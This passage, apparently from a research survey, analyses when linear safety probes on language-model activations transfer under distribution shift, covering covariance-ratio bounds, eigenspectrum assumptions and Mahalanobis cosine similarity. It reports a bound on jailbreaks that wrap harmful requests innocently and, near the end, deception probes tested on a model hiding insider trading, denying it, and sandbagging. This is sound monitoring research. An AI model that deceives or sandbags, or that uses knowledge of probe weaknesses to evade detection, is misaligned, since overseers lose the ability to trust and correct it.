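This is the second-moment matrix with a weight on each input. The weight is 0.25 for a prompt that is 50% likely to be harmful and 0.0099 for one that is 99% likely to be. Source data full of clear-cut examples can therefore vary widely and still provide little information about some of the predictor's coefficients.

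In the two-feature example, every prompt has p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so the factor cancels and the trace is 50.5, as before. The standard large-sample approximation for the expected excess logistic loss is trace/(2n), or 0.0025 with 10,000 prompts. Excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess logistic loss, a conversion similar to the earlier one, so the expected excess error is at most about 7 percentage points.

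Ge and colleagues also prove that no method that trains only on source data can do better than a fixed fraction of trace/n in the worst case. Importance weighting therefore can't improve on plain training here by more than a constant factor, and its rate is never smaller than plain training's. This result is stronger than Shimodaira's, because he compared plain training only with weighted versions of it, and only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

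They work through an example where the shift is at right angles to w*. The source inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, and the target inputs lie on the same sphere moved by a distance r. This shift doesn't change any prompt's probability of being harmful, but the trace is still of order d + r². A trained probe's weights are never exactly at right angles to the shift, so a large enough r turns a tiny error in the weights into a large change in score.

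For this example, Ge and colleagues need n to be at least of order d⁴(1 + r⁶), up to a logarithmic factor. With 4,096 activations and no shift, d⁴ is about 280 trillion. They say that this requirement may not be tight, since it comes from a general argument that covers many models, and the rate may well hold at much smaller n. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover any safety probe trained so far.

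The *Lecture 3* slides for Feng and Tian (2024) give two conditions for this kind of transfer. The model must contain the true rule, and the source risk must curve enough around w* to determine w* from the data. Σ_S^(-1) and I_S^(-1) measure this curvature.

### An additive bound

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, take the additive route of Ben-David and colleagues and extend it from classification to other losses, including those for regression. Their discrepancy is the largest difference between S and T in the average loss of one predictor in H measured against another:

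disc(S, T) = max over h, h' in H of |E_T[ℓ(h(x), h'(x))] − E_S[ℓ(h(x), h'(x))]|.

Let h_S and h_T be the best predictors in H for each domain. For a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute error, the target risk of h is at most the sum of

- the target risk of h_T,
- the average loss between h and h_S on source inputs,
- the discrepancy, and
- the average loss between h_S and h_T on target inputs.

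(The printed theorem averages the last item over source inputs, but the proof uses target inputs.)

For the 0/1 loss, the discrepancy equals the distance d_H, which was 0.49 in the two-feature example. The new bound gives 5% + 0 + 49% + 0 = 54% for the content reader and 55% for the format reader. Both values are still vacuous, though they are ten points lower than under the earlier distance bound because the new bound counts the unavoidable errors once instead of three times.

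Squared loss breaks the triangle inequality. With a shared w*, though, a similar bound follows in one line:

vᵀΣ_T v = vᵀΣ_S v + vᵀ(Σ_T − Σ_S)v ≤ source excess + disc(S, T).

If H contains all weight vectors of length at most Λ, the discrepancy is 4Λ² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of Σ_T − Σ_S. In the example, with Λ = 0.9, that is 3.24 × 0.98 ≈ 3.18. The bound on the format reader's target excess is then 3.21, and the true value is 1.62. Even a probe that scores every prompt zero has an excess of only 0.81.

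Unlike the κ bound, this one doesn't shrink to zero as the source excess does, but it is more useful when there are directions in which S doesn't vary at all. If T varies by 0.0001 in such a direction, κ is infinite, but the direction can add no more than about 0.0003 to the target excess if no weight vector is longer than 0.9. Mansour and colleagues also prove that unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the discrepancy, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

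### Harmful requests in an unfamiliar wrapper

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a bound that applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks. They trained language models on trick questions, such as whether staying up late makes a life longer because it adds waking hours. They hoped that a model that learned to recognize misleading wording would also recognize a harmful request that was worded innocently.

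The analysis splits a prompt into its meaning z and its surface n, which covers wording and framing. It approximates the model's internal representation as the linear function Wz + Vn. A linear safety readout with weights β is used to classify whether the model should refuse. A wrapper changes n but not z or the correct decision. A perfectly robust model would have V = 0.

Training on several families of trick question shows the model some surface directions and not others. The bound uses these quantities:

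- ρ is the typical size of the change that the wrapper makes to n.
- α, the overlap angle, says how much of that change lies in directions that training covered. It is 0° if all of it does and 90° if none does.
- g measures the variation in the weakest covered direction. (Wang and colleagues write κ_tr, but it is unrelated to the covariance ratio.)
- η is the error in recovering the meaning of the training questions, relative to how much their meaning varies.
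- L is the model's greatest sensitivity to directions that training did not cover.

For any margin γ > 0, the share of wrapped prompts on which the readout is wrong is at most

P(unwrapped margin ≤ γ) + (‖β‖ρ/γ) · [(η/g) cos α + L sin α].

The proof has three steps. First, if the readout is wrong on a wrapped prompt, either its margin on the plain prompt was at most γ or the wrapper moved the score by at least γ. Second, by Markov's inequality, the probability of a move of at least γ is at most the average move divided by γ. Third, the average move splits into a covered part and an uncovered part. In the covered directions, a model that recovers the same meaning across many kinds of surface must have a small V, but this constraint is weakest where the surface varied least. The bound therefore divides by g, which plays the same role as the small eigenvalue of Σ_S in the two-feature example.

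Training error does not limit the error from the part of the change that training leaves uncovered. For example, with the invented values ‖β‖ρ/γ = 2, η/g = 0.1 and L = 0.3, the wrapper adds at most 20 percentage points of error with full overlap and at most 60 with none. At an angle of 30°, training covers three quarters of the squared change, but the limit is 47 points, mostly from the uncovered quarter. Better training on the same trick questions would reduce η but might leave L unchanged or increase it.

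Wang and colleagues offer the bound as a qualitative explanation and did not estimate α, g or L in their experiments. On three models and three jailbreak benchmarks, adding the trick questions before ordinary safety training reduced the rate of successful attacks in all nine combinations, by 12 points on average. These results fit the theory but don't test it, because nobody knows whether the gains were larger where the overlap was greater. The gains may also have come from the 681 questions, out of 72,000 used in training, that the team classed as safety-related. The team did not repeat the training without them.

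### When no single set of weights fits both domains

The κ bound requires a shared w*, which covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose y = x² without noise, and the predictor is a line through the origin, wx. The best slope on a domain is E[x³]/E[x²]. This is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75 if S is uniform on [0, 1], and (15/4)/(7/3) ≈ 1.61 if T is uniform on [1, 2].

The labelling rule is identical in both domains, and κ is (7/3)/(1/3) = 7. A line with slope 0.75 has zero source excess, so the bound implies that its target excess is also zero. Its true target excess is (1.61 − 0.75)² × 7/3 = 1.71, ten times the error of 0.17 that remains with the best target slope, 1.61. More source data would not reduce this excess, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.75 slope.

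The problem would remain even if the source and target overlapped. If 1% of S came from [1, 2], B would be 100, and the best source slope would still be only 0.81, with a target excess of 1.50. The line would fit this source rather well, with an average squared error of 0.03.

The κ bound can be repaired with an extra term. Let w_S and w_T be the best weights for each domain, and call the target excess of w_S the gap. Then

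√(target excess) ≤ √(κ × source excess) + √gap.

The gap is at most the average squared difference between w_S·x and the true average label on T, which is at most B times the same average on S. In the last example this gives 100 × 0.03 = 3, compared with a true gap of 1.50. So the bound depends on the density ratio again as soon as the rule is not exactly linear. This matters for probes, because nobody expects harmfulness to be exactly linear in a model's activations, and in thousands of dimensions B can be so large that even slight curvature makes the bound vacuous.

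If the model is misspecified, importance weighting still finds w_T given enough data, though it uses data inefficiently when the model is correct. Ge and colleagues prove that plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong weights under misspecification, but their guarantee for importance weighting requires a bounded density ratio.

Richer features are another remedy. If the predictor can use both x and x², the rule is exactly linear, with weights 0 and 1 in both domains, and the κ bound holds even when S covers only [0, 1] and T only [1, 2]. But x and x² are similar on [0, 1], so the source data barely determine how to divide the weight between them, and κ rises from 7 to 157.

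Adding features can also mean that S and T no longer share a w*. In a toy example from Kostin and colleagues, two causes and some noise determine y, and two further features are consequences of y with noise of their own. A regression on all four features has a squared risk of 1/3 in S. If the baseline of one consequence shifts by t in T, every prediction shifts by t/3, because the regression gives that feature a weight of 1/3, and the target risk becomes 1/3 + t²/9. With all four features in x, this shift changes p(y|x), and a κ computed from the inputs does not detect it. A regression that leaves out the unstable feature has a risk of 1/2 in both domains. This is worse than the full regression when t = 1 but much better when t = 3, where the full regression's risk is 1.33.

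## Which eigenspectrum assumptions keep the linear bound informative?

The covariance ratio κ can be very large or infinite if S varies far less than T in even one direction. Activations have thousands of directions, and in many machine-learning datasets a few directions hold most of the variance while a long tail holds very little. Suppose that in one tail direction S has an eigenvalue of 0.0000001 and T has variance 0.001. Then κ is at least 10,000, and the bound allows a target excess of 100 when the source excess is 0.01.

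Limiting the size of the weight errors helps, as it does with the additive bound. If T varies by only 0.001 in the tail direction, a weight error of 1 adds 0.001 to the target excess.

### A floor under the source eigenvalues

Replace Σ_S with Σ_S + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This adds λ to every source eigenvalue. Let κ_λ be the top eigenvalue of (Σ_S + λI)^(-1/2) Σ_T (Σ_S + λI)^(-1/2). With v = w − w* for the weight error, the substitution that gave the κ bound now gives

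vᵀΣ_T v ≤ κ_λ · vᵀ(Σ_S + λI)v,

which is the same as

target excess ≤ κ_λ × (source excess + λ‖w − w*‖²).

The regularised ratio κ_λ is at most κ and at most the top target eigenvalue divided by λ, so it is always finite. Using it introduces the term λ‖w − w*‖² into the bound. A developer knows w but not w*, so must assume some limit on the length of w*.

The floor doesn't help if the probe's error lies in a weak source direction where T varies a lot. In the two-feature example, setting λ = 0.1 lowers the ratio from 50 to 8.3 but raises the format reader's bracket from 0.0324 to 0.1944, so the product of the two stays at 1.62.

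The same λ gives a way to count how many directions matter. The effective dimension of S is

N(λ) = trace(Σ_S(Σ_S + λI)^(-1)) = Σ_i s_i/(s_i + λ),

where s_i is the source eigenvalue in direction i. A direction counts as nearly 1 if s_i is far above λ and as nearly 0 if it is far below. Fan, Guo and Shi (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift*, use this definition for kernel methods, which are linear predictors on a very large or infinite set of features. With 4,096 directions, eigenvalues s_i = i⁻² and λ = 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 154. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ‖w‖², then has a source excess of at most about σ²N(λ)/n + λ‖w*‖². The 154 takes the place of the 4,096 in the formula for ordinary least squares.

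### One source and three targets

This example keeps the source eigenvalues s_i at i⁻² (1, 0.25, 0.11 and so on) and assumes that T has the same eigenvectors. If T's eigenvalues t_i fall faster than the source's, as i⁻³, the ratio t_i/s_i is 1/i. If they fall equally fast, as i⁻², it is 1, and if they fall more slowly, as i⁻¹, it is i. The ratio never exceeds 1 in the first two cases, however many directions there are. In the third it grows without limit as directions are added, and κ is 4,096.

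For the third target, the regularised ratio in direction i is i/(1 + λi²). This peaks at i = 1/√λ, so κ_λ is 1/(2√λ), or 50 for λ = 0.0001. The value of λ that makes the bound smallest is the source excess divided by ‖w − w*‖², and it gives

target excess ≤ ‖w − w*‖ × √(source excess).

If the source excess is 0.0001 and the weight error has length 1, the limit is 0.01, compared with 0.41 under the plain κ bound. Because the limit is proportional to the square root of the source excess, halving it requires dividing the source excess by four.

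A developer also has to learn the weights. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the exact trace formula for Gaussian inputs, which has n − d − 1 in its denominator. The expected excess of least squares therefore grows sharply as the number of examples n approaches the number of weights d. With 4,200 examples and unit noise, the expected excess is about 40 even if T equals S.

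Truncation avoids this by fitting only the k strongest source directions and setting the other weights to zero. The expected target excess becomes approximately

(σ²/n) · Σ_{i≤k} t_i/s_i + Σ_{i>k} t_i(w*_i)².

The first term is variance, which grows with k because each extra direction is harder to learn. The second is bias, the signal that the truncated fit leaves out. If w* has length 1, the bias is at most t_{k+1}, which happens when all of the signal sits in the first omitted direction. The table gives the results for 10,000 examples, unit noise and this worst case. (A predictor that always outputs zero has an excess of at most 1.)

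| Target eigenvalues | κ | Trace | Excess, fitting all 4,096 directions | Best k | Excess, fitting k directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i⁻³ | 1 | 8.9 | 0.0015 | 30 | 0.0004 |
| i⁻² | 1 | 4,096 | 0.69 | 26 | 0.0040 |
| i⁻¹ | 4,096 | 8.4 million | 1,421 | 21 | 0.069 |

In the third row, the truncated fit has a source excess of 0.0042. The κ bound then limits the target excess to 17. The regularised bound limits it to 0.074, barely above the true value of 0.069.

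For the third target, the best k grows as n^(1/3) and the excess falls as n^(-1/3), so halving the excess takes eight times as many labels. The excess falls as n^(-2/3) for the second target and almost as fast as 1/n for the first.

### What each assumption buys

The simplest assumption is that the smallest source eigenvalue is above zero. In *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) require every eigenvalue of both matrices to lie between some constant τ and 1/τ, which implies κ ≤ 1/τ². This makes κ finite but not necessarily small. The example meets the requirement with τ = 1/4,096², which limits κ only to about 280 trillion.

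A much more useful assumption is that the target T varies at most C times as much as the source S in every direction. Then κ ≤ C, however small the source eigenvalues are. This is weaker than assuming a bounded density ratio.

Many papers also assume that the two matrices commute, meaning that they have the same eigenvectors. This turns κ into a simple comparison of eigenvalues. Without this assumption, κ can be large even when the eigenvalues are identical, because a small rotation can increase it sharply if the spectrum is steep. For example, if a two-dimensional source has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and the target is the source rotated by 10 degrees, κ is 4.7. If the smaller eigenvalue is 0.0001 instead, the same rotation gives a κ of 303.

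Under polynomial decay, s_i = i^(-a), the effective dimension grows only as λ^(-1/a). Fan and colleagues note that the decay and growth conditions are equivalent for a > 1. Faster decay leaves fewer directions to learn, but it does not by itself limit κ. If the source eigenvalues fell as i⁻⁴ and the target's as i⁻¹, κ would be 4,096³, or about 69 billion.

The last assumption is that the labelling rule w* lies entirely in the leading directions. If it does, truncation adds no bias, however much T varies in the tail. In the third row of the table, if w* were confined to the first ten directions, a developer could set k = 10 and reduce the excess from 0.069 to 0.0055.

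The two-feature example breaks this assumption. The correct weights are (0.9, 0), and half of their squared length lies in the weak direction, where content and format disagree. Keeping only the strong direction gives weights of (0.45, 0.45). This probe outputs a score of zero whenever content and format disagree, so its predictions in those cases are no better than chance. Its accuracy is 94.6% in S and 72.5% in T.

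### Probes that fit their training data exactly

When there are fewer training examples than activations, least squares has many solutions that fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. This solution can still predict well on new data, which statisticians call benign overfitting. It does so when a few strong directions hold the signal and the noise is spread so thinly across a very large number of weak directions that it hardly changes the predictions.

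Mallinar and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, work out what a shift does to such a model when S and T have the same eigenvectors. They multiply the variance in the k leading directions by α and the variance in the tail by β. Their main condition is that the tail's total variance be at least a constant times n times its largest eigenvalue. Up to constant factors, and in units of the noise variance, the noise then contributes

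k/n + n/R_k on S and αk/n + βn/R_k on T.

Here R_k is the squared sum of the tail eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. If all the tail eigenvalues are equal, R_k is the number of tail directions.

The paper calls a shift beneficial if the excess risk is lower on T than on S, and malignant if it is higher. A shift is malignant if it increases the variance in both groups of directions, and beneficial if it decreases both. If one increases and the other decreases, the result depends on which term dominates. For example, with n = 1,000, k = 10, α = 2 and β = 0.1, the leading variance doubles and the tail variance shrinks to a tenth. The contribution then falls from 0.11 to 0.03 if R_k = 10,000, because the tail term dominates, but rises from 0.011 to 0.020 if R_k = 1,000,000, because the tail term was already small. The paper calls these regimes mildly and severely overparameterised,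 respectively.

Extra tail directions protect against shifts in the tail, where the excess still goes to zero with more data if β grows more slowly than R_k/n. They don't protect against shifts in the leading directions, where the condition is that α grows more slowly than n/k.

A probe rarely reaches the severe regime, because R_k can't exceed the number of activations. With 4,096 activations and k = 10, the tail term is smaller than the leading term only if n is below about 200, so changes in the tail will matter for most probes that interpolate.

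Mallinar and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, which they reduced to two classes. These data have no exactly linear labelling rule, and the shifts change the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. Blurring the test images removed variance, and accuracy improved. Adding noise increased the variance in the tail, and accuracy fell. Applying both lowered the leading variance and raised the tail. As predicted, this helped the severely overparameterised models and hurt the mildly overparameterised ones. (The paper's text gives 500 training images for the mild case and 2,000 for the severe one, which is the reverse of its own definition and probably a slip.)

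Small neural networks trained on synthetic data also behaved like the linear interpolator when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, regardless of the network's width. With fewer dimensions than examples, both kinds of shift increased the error relative to S, and the malignant shift increased it more.

### When the target's tail has a different shape

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop the requirement of shared eigenvectors and allow any target second-moment matrix. They study ridge regression, with the minimum-norm interpolator as a special case. Their bound contains the covariance ratio only for the k leading directions. In the tail, it depends on the overall size of the target's variation, not on the ratio in each direction.

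This removes the problem that made κ infinite. With far more weak directions than training examples, the examples cover only a small part of the tail, and a new input is nearly orthogonal to that part. The noise the model fitted there has little effect on its prediction, whichever tail directions the input lies along. As far as the bias is concerned, the target's largest tail eigenvalue may even be about r_k/n times the source's, where r_k is the tail's total variance divided by its largest eigenvalue.

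These results require r_k to be larger than n, and not every long tail meets that condition. With eigenvalues of i⁻², r_k is only about k + 1.5, so with 10,000 examples k would have to be about 10,000, but the theorem requires k to be well below n. An explicit ridge penalty can make up for the missing tail, because Tang and colleagues add the penalty to the tail's total variance in their definition of r_k. A developer with a steep spectrum therefore shouldn't expect an unregularised probe to overfit harmlessly.

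Ridge regression does badly when T varies a lot in the tail. Tang and colleagues construct a source with k eigenvalues of 1, followed by roughly √n eigenvalues of about 1/√n. Ridge regression reaches an excess of order 1/n when T varies only in the k leading directions, but no penalty brings the excess below order 1/√n when T varies equally in all directions. With 10,000 examples, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.01, up to constants.

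Principal component regression estimates the k leading directions from the data and fits only those. It still reaches order 1/n on this target, but it relies on w* lying in those directions. Ridge regression only shrinks the tail weights, so some noise remains in them and T amplifies it.

### Easy shifts, hard shifts and wider models

Tripuraneni and colleagues rank shifts by difficulty. For each source eigenvector, they divide T's variance in that direction by the source eigenvalue. A shift is hard if this ratio is larger in the weaker source directions and T has at least as much total variance as S. It is easy if the ratio is larger in the stronger directions and T has no more total variance than S. In the worked example, the target with eigenvalues i⁻³ is an easy shift and the one with i⁻¹ is a hard shift. Many pairs of shifts can't be ranked because the ratio rises and falls across the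 eigenvectors.

They apply this to random feature regression, a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. For Gaussian inputs, equal total variance and little label noise, a harder shift always gives a higher error. Once the hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, adding more units lowers the error on both distributions and narrows the gap between a harder and an easier target. (The proofs of these two effects assume no ridge penalty.)

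In this regime, the target error is also an exact linear function of the source error as network width changes. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this with published accuracies of image classifiers. For each point of source accuracy, target accuracy rose by 1.37 points on a greyscale version of a newer ImageNet test set and by 0.95 points on a set of images that annotators found easy to agree on.

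The line is less useful to probe developers than it sounds. Its slope depends on the shift, so fitting it requires labelled target data for several models. A linear probe also has no hidden layer to widen.

### Fitting the estimator to the shift

The best truncation point depends on T, so a developer who knows both matrices can do better than one who knows only S. The optimal estimator of Liu and colleagues multiplies an unbiased estimate of the weights by a matrix A, called a preconditioner. Setting A to the identity leaves the estimate unchanged, and changing some of the identity's diagonal entries to zero truncates it. The best A minimises the variance plus the worst-case squared bias over all w* up to a given length, with both terms measured on T. This problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

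Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, does something similar without requiring either matrix. It fits the weights in the strong source directions first and leaves those in the weak directions near zero. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen step size, it achieves the best possible rate for all three targets in the worked example, up to logarithmic factors.

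They also show that target performance can stall while source performance improves. Suppose the source eigenvalues are i⁻² and T varies equally in the first d₀ directions, with less variation beyond them. The guaranteed target excess hardly falls until there are about d₀³ examples (8,000 for d₀ = 20, 125,000 for d₀ = 50), and then it falls quickly. Meanwhile the source excess falls steadily, so a developer watching only the source curve would not see the stall.

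Spectral algorithms, which include ridge regression, gradient descent and truncation, differ in how they treat small eigenvalues. Fan and colleagues prove that these algorithms reach the best possible rate without weighting if the density ratio is bounded. If the ratio is unbounded, they may not, so Fan and colleagues use importance weighting. For a w* of finite length and target eigenvalues of i⁻², the squared error falls as n^(-2/3) when the ratio is bounded. If only the ratio's moments are bounded, the guarantee for weighted algorithms weakens to n^(-1/2). Capping the weights at a suitable value brings the rate arbitrarily close to n^(-2/3).

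Even this weaker condition limits how fast the moments of r(x) can grow, and shifting the mean of a Gaussian violates it. For a shift of length δ, the average of r(x)^p under S is exp(δ²p(p − 1)/2), which exceeds the limit once p is large enough. The κ bound still covers such a shift for a linear rule. *TILT* (2026) proves an error bound for smooth nonlinear predictors that does not need r(x) to be bounded or smooth. It too relies on a floor, here λ, which keeps the regularised ratio r(x)/(1 + λr(x)) from exceeding 1/λ.

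A difference between S and T can also help. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study the case where the developer also has some labelled target examples. Their method fits an interpolator to the source data, then moves it as little as possible until it also fits the target data exactly. This lowers the bias but adds variance from the source noise. If the source matrix is α times the target's, with α > 1 (so κ is 1/α), the bias stays the same and the added variance falls by a factor of α, because the same noise matters less when the inputs vary more. Kim and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" covariate shift. A weaker version of this result holds if only the leading eigenvectors match.

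Probes may seldom benefit from a source that is a scaled-up copy of the target. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that input standardisation and the normalisation layers inside neural networks both tend to equalise total variance, which rules out such a source.

A difference in covariance between the domains can help when a model is trained on labelled data from both. In *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a case where a source with a different covariance matrix helps more than a matching one if it has fewer examples than the target, and less if it has more. Song and colleagues find a similar effect for interpolators, where greater differences between the domains reduce the risk if the source sample is small relative to the dimension. Neither result applies to a developer with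 no target labels.

### What unlabelled activations can confirm

Estimates of Σ_S and Σ_T from unlabelled activations also give κ_λ, the decay of their eigenvalues and the alignment of their eigenvectors. The estimates are least reliable for the small eigenvalues, on which κ depends most.

Suppose every true source eigenvalue is 1. When the dimension d and the sample size n are both large, the sample eigenvalues range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Yang and colleagues extend to pairs of datasets. With 4,096 activations and 10,000 inputs, the range is 0.13 to 2.69. If T is identical to S, the true κ is 1, but an analyst who knew Σ_T exactly and estimated Σ_S would get 1/0.13, or about 7.7. Estimating Σ_T from another 10,000 inputs would raise this to about 9.4. With fewer inputs than activations, some sample eigenvalues are exactly zero.

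Regularisation also makes estimation easier. For Gaussian inputs, the relative error in estimating Σ_S + λI is of order √(N(λ)/n). With source eigenvalues of i⁻², λ = 0.0001 and 10,000 inputs, that is √(154/10,000), or about 12%. So a developer can estimate κ_λ reasonably well in cases where an estimate of κ would be worthless.

Collecting more inputs is easy for T, since a deployed system produces them all the time, but it can be impossible for S. The source is the population the labelled examples came from, which may be a fixed collection of, say, 10,000 prompts.

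Individual directions are harder to estimate than κ_λ. Tang and colleagues bound the error in the estimated leading subspace by a multiple of

s_1/(s_k − s_{k+1}) × √(r/n),

where r is the total source variance divided by its largest eigenvalue. (A small term for the confidence level is left out.) In the worked example, the gap between the 21st and 22nd eigenvalues is 0.0002. Ignoring constants, getting the bound down to 0.1 would take about four billion inputs. The bound is pessimistic, because mixing up two directions with nearly equal eigenvalues usually does little harm. But a developer who sees no clear gap in the spectrum has no natural place to truncate.

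We can't tell from unlabelled data which directions carry the signal, and we can tell from source labels only in the directions that S covers. In the 1,000th direction of the worked example, S has an eigenvalue of 0.000001 and the third target has one of 0.001. A true weight of 10 in that direction would add 0.0001 to the variance that the rule explains in S and 0.1 to what it explains in T. Yet with 10,000 labelled examples and unit noise, the standard error of that weight is about 13, so we could not distinguish a weight of 10 from zero using the source data.

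## Can the geometry of a model's activations predict which probes will transfer?

The covariance ratio κ is the same for every probe because it assumes the worst error that any set of weights could contain. But two probes with equal source accuracy can lose very different amounts of accuracy on the same target, depending on the direction of their weight vectors.

*How are linear representations learned?*, a 2026 paper, works out a simple case in which a network's inputs are squares and circles, each red or blue. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a shape direction for red, and the blue direction is calculated the same way. A probe that uses the red direction separates the average blue square from the average blue circle in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 1, the probe transfers fully.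 If it is 0, the two blue averages get the same score, and if it is negative, the probe ranks them in the wrong order. Something similar may have happened to the deception probe that scored an AUROC of 0.374.

The ordinary cosine gives every direction equal weight, which suits data that vary equally in all directions, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that its data had an effective dimension below 100 in an activation space of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can therefore differ in thousands of directions in which the data hardly vary and still classify inputs almost identically.

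### Weighting the angle by the target's covariance

Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) corrects for this. Let w_S be the weights of a probe trained on S, w_T those of a probe trained on labelled data from T, and Σ the covariance of the target activations around their own mean. Then

MCS = w_SᵀΣw_T / (√(w_SᵀΣw_S) · √(w_TᵀΣw_T)).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores across target inputs. In the two-feature example, the content reader and the format reader have weights at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their scores correlate at 0.98 in S and 0 in T, where the format reader performs at chance.

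In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested the measure on three language models and 24 datasets, which cover truthfulness, gender classification and general text tasks such as sentiment. For each pair of datasets, they used half of the target data to train the reference probe and estimate Σ, and the other half to measure the source probe's AUROC. A straight line fitted to AUROC against similarity accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in all eight combinations of model, layer and subject (R² from 0.935 to 0.994). With the ordinary cosine, R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

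This result depends on the correlations between activations. When the team kept only each activation's variance, R² on the general text tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

Probes can also transfer well between models despite a low ordinary cosine similarity. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes from one language model to another by rotating their weights. On a set of maths problems, the moved probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with probes trained on the new model, but reached about 95% of those probes' above-chance AUROC.

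### Why the relation is almost a straight line

Suppose that the two classes are equally common in T and that a probe's scores within each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Let s be the probe's signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the gap between the average scores of the two classes divided by the standard deviation within a class. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is then Gaussian too, with a mean of s and a standard deviation of √2 in the same units. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

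AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

The similarity also depends on s. Let z be the highest signal-to-noise ratio that any linear probe can reach on T, and take the probe that reaches it as the reference. Ying and colleagues show that

MCS = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)),

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as z grows. Both AUROC and MCS rise steeply at first and then level off, and they do so at similar rates. Plotting one against the other therefore cancels most of the curvature and leaves a line with a slope of about 1/√π, or 0.56.

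| Signal-to-noise ratio s | MCS, for large z | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

There is a simpler way to see this. If z is large, the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, so its score is practically the label. MCS is then the correlation between the source probe's score and the correct labels, and it is no surprise that this correlation tracks AUROC. In the experiments z was always above 22. (Some of that is probably overfitting. One dataset has 371 examples, so half of it is about 185, and with 8,192 activations a linear rule can fit almost any labelling of 185 points.)

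Four departures from these conditions weaken the linear fit:

- Σ includes only the variation within classes and leaves out the difference between their averages. MCS then equals s/z, AUROC is an S-shaped function of it, and R² falls from 0.98 to 0.83.
- The reference probe is the difference between the class averages, as in the example with squares and circles, instead of a logistic regression or a similar method. R² falls to 0.79.
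- Even the best linear probe separates the classes poorly. Each task then has its own slope, and R² was 0.67 in a simulation with z between 0.1 and 2.
- One class is much rarer than the other. This also changes the slope, and R² was 0.84 in a simulation where the rarer class made up anywhere from 50% to 0.4% of the data.

Class imbalance matters for safety classifiers because harmful inputs are usually rare. A probe with s = 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 at any class balance, but for large z its MCS falls from 0.71 when half of inputs are harmful to 0.20 when 1% are.

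MCS requires labelled target data to train the reference probe. A developer who has such data can measure the source probe's AUROC on them directly, so MCS is more useful for explaining why a probe transferred than for predicting whether one will. Ying and colleagues suggest replacing the reference with a direction found by an unsupervised method, which would not need labels, but they have not tested this.

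### Choosing the directions a probe may use

A probe can have high source accuracy without having found a model's main representation of a concept. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that a linear probe can succeed on any sufficiently rich set of features, even random ones. The concept may dominate the activations, or it may be a small linear part of a much larger curved structure, and this difference can affect the probe's accuracy on new data.

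Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether restricting a probe to certain directions would help it transfer. They trained probes on 231 answers from Llama-3.1-8B in role-played scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. The three targets were

- reports in which the model, acting as a trader, could hide its use of insider information (AUROC 0.706),
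- later answers in which it could deny having used any (0.874), and
- sandbagging, where it deliberately did badly on some tasks (0.606).

Yoo and Skapars then rewrote the activations as principal components and kept the first 100. The first component is the direction in which the source activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Probes trained on target labels within these 100 components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the components contained the information needed to classify the target data.

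Next they searched for a good subset. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved target AUROC, while still fitting the probe's weights on source data alone. The search stopped after 15, 8 and 14 components on average. Probes restricted to these scored 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the probes trained on target labels. Since the search itself uses target labels, it shows what is possible but isn't a method for a developer who has none. (The scores come from target examples held out of the search.)

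Choosing the same number of components by variance worked only on the easy target, the denials. A component's variance measures how much the source answers differ along it, and those differences may come from topic or style. The search on the full target data chose seven components for the denials, none among the first 27. Truncation, which keeps the strongest source directions, would have discarded most of them.

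The source probe's weights were no better a guide. A probe gives large weights to whatever separates its training examples, including surface cues such as an explicit "No". Of the 15 components with the largest weights, one was also in the set chosen for the reports, one was in the set for sandbagging and none were in the set for the denials.

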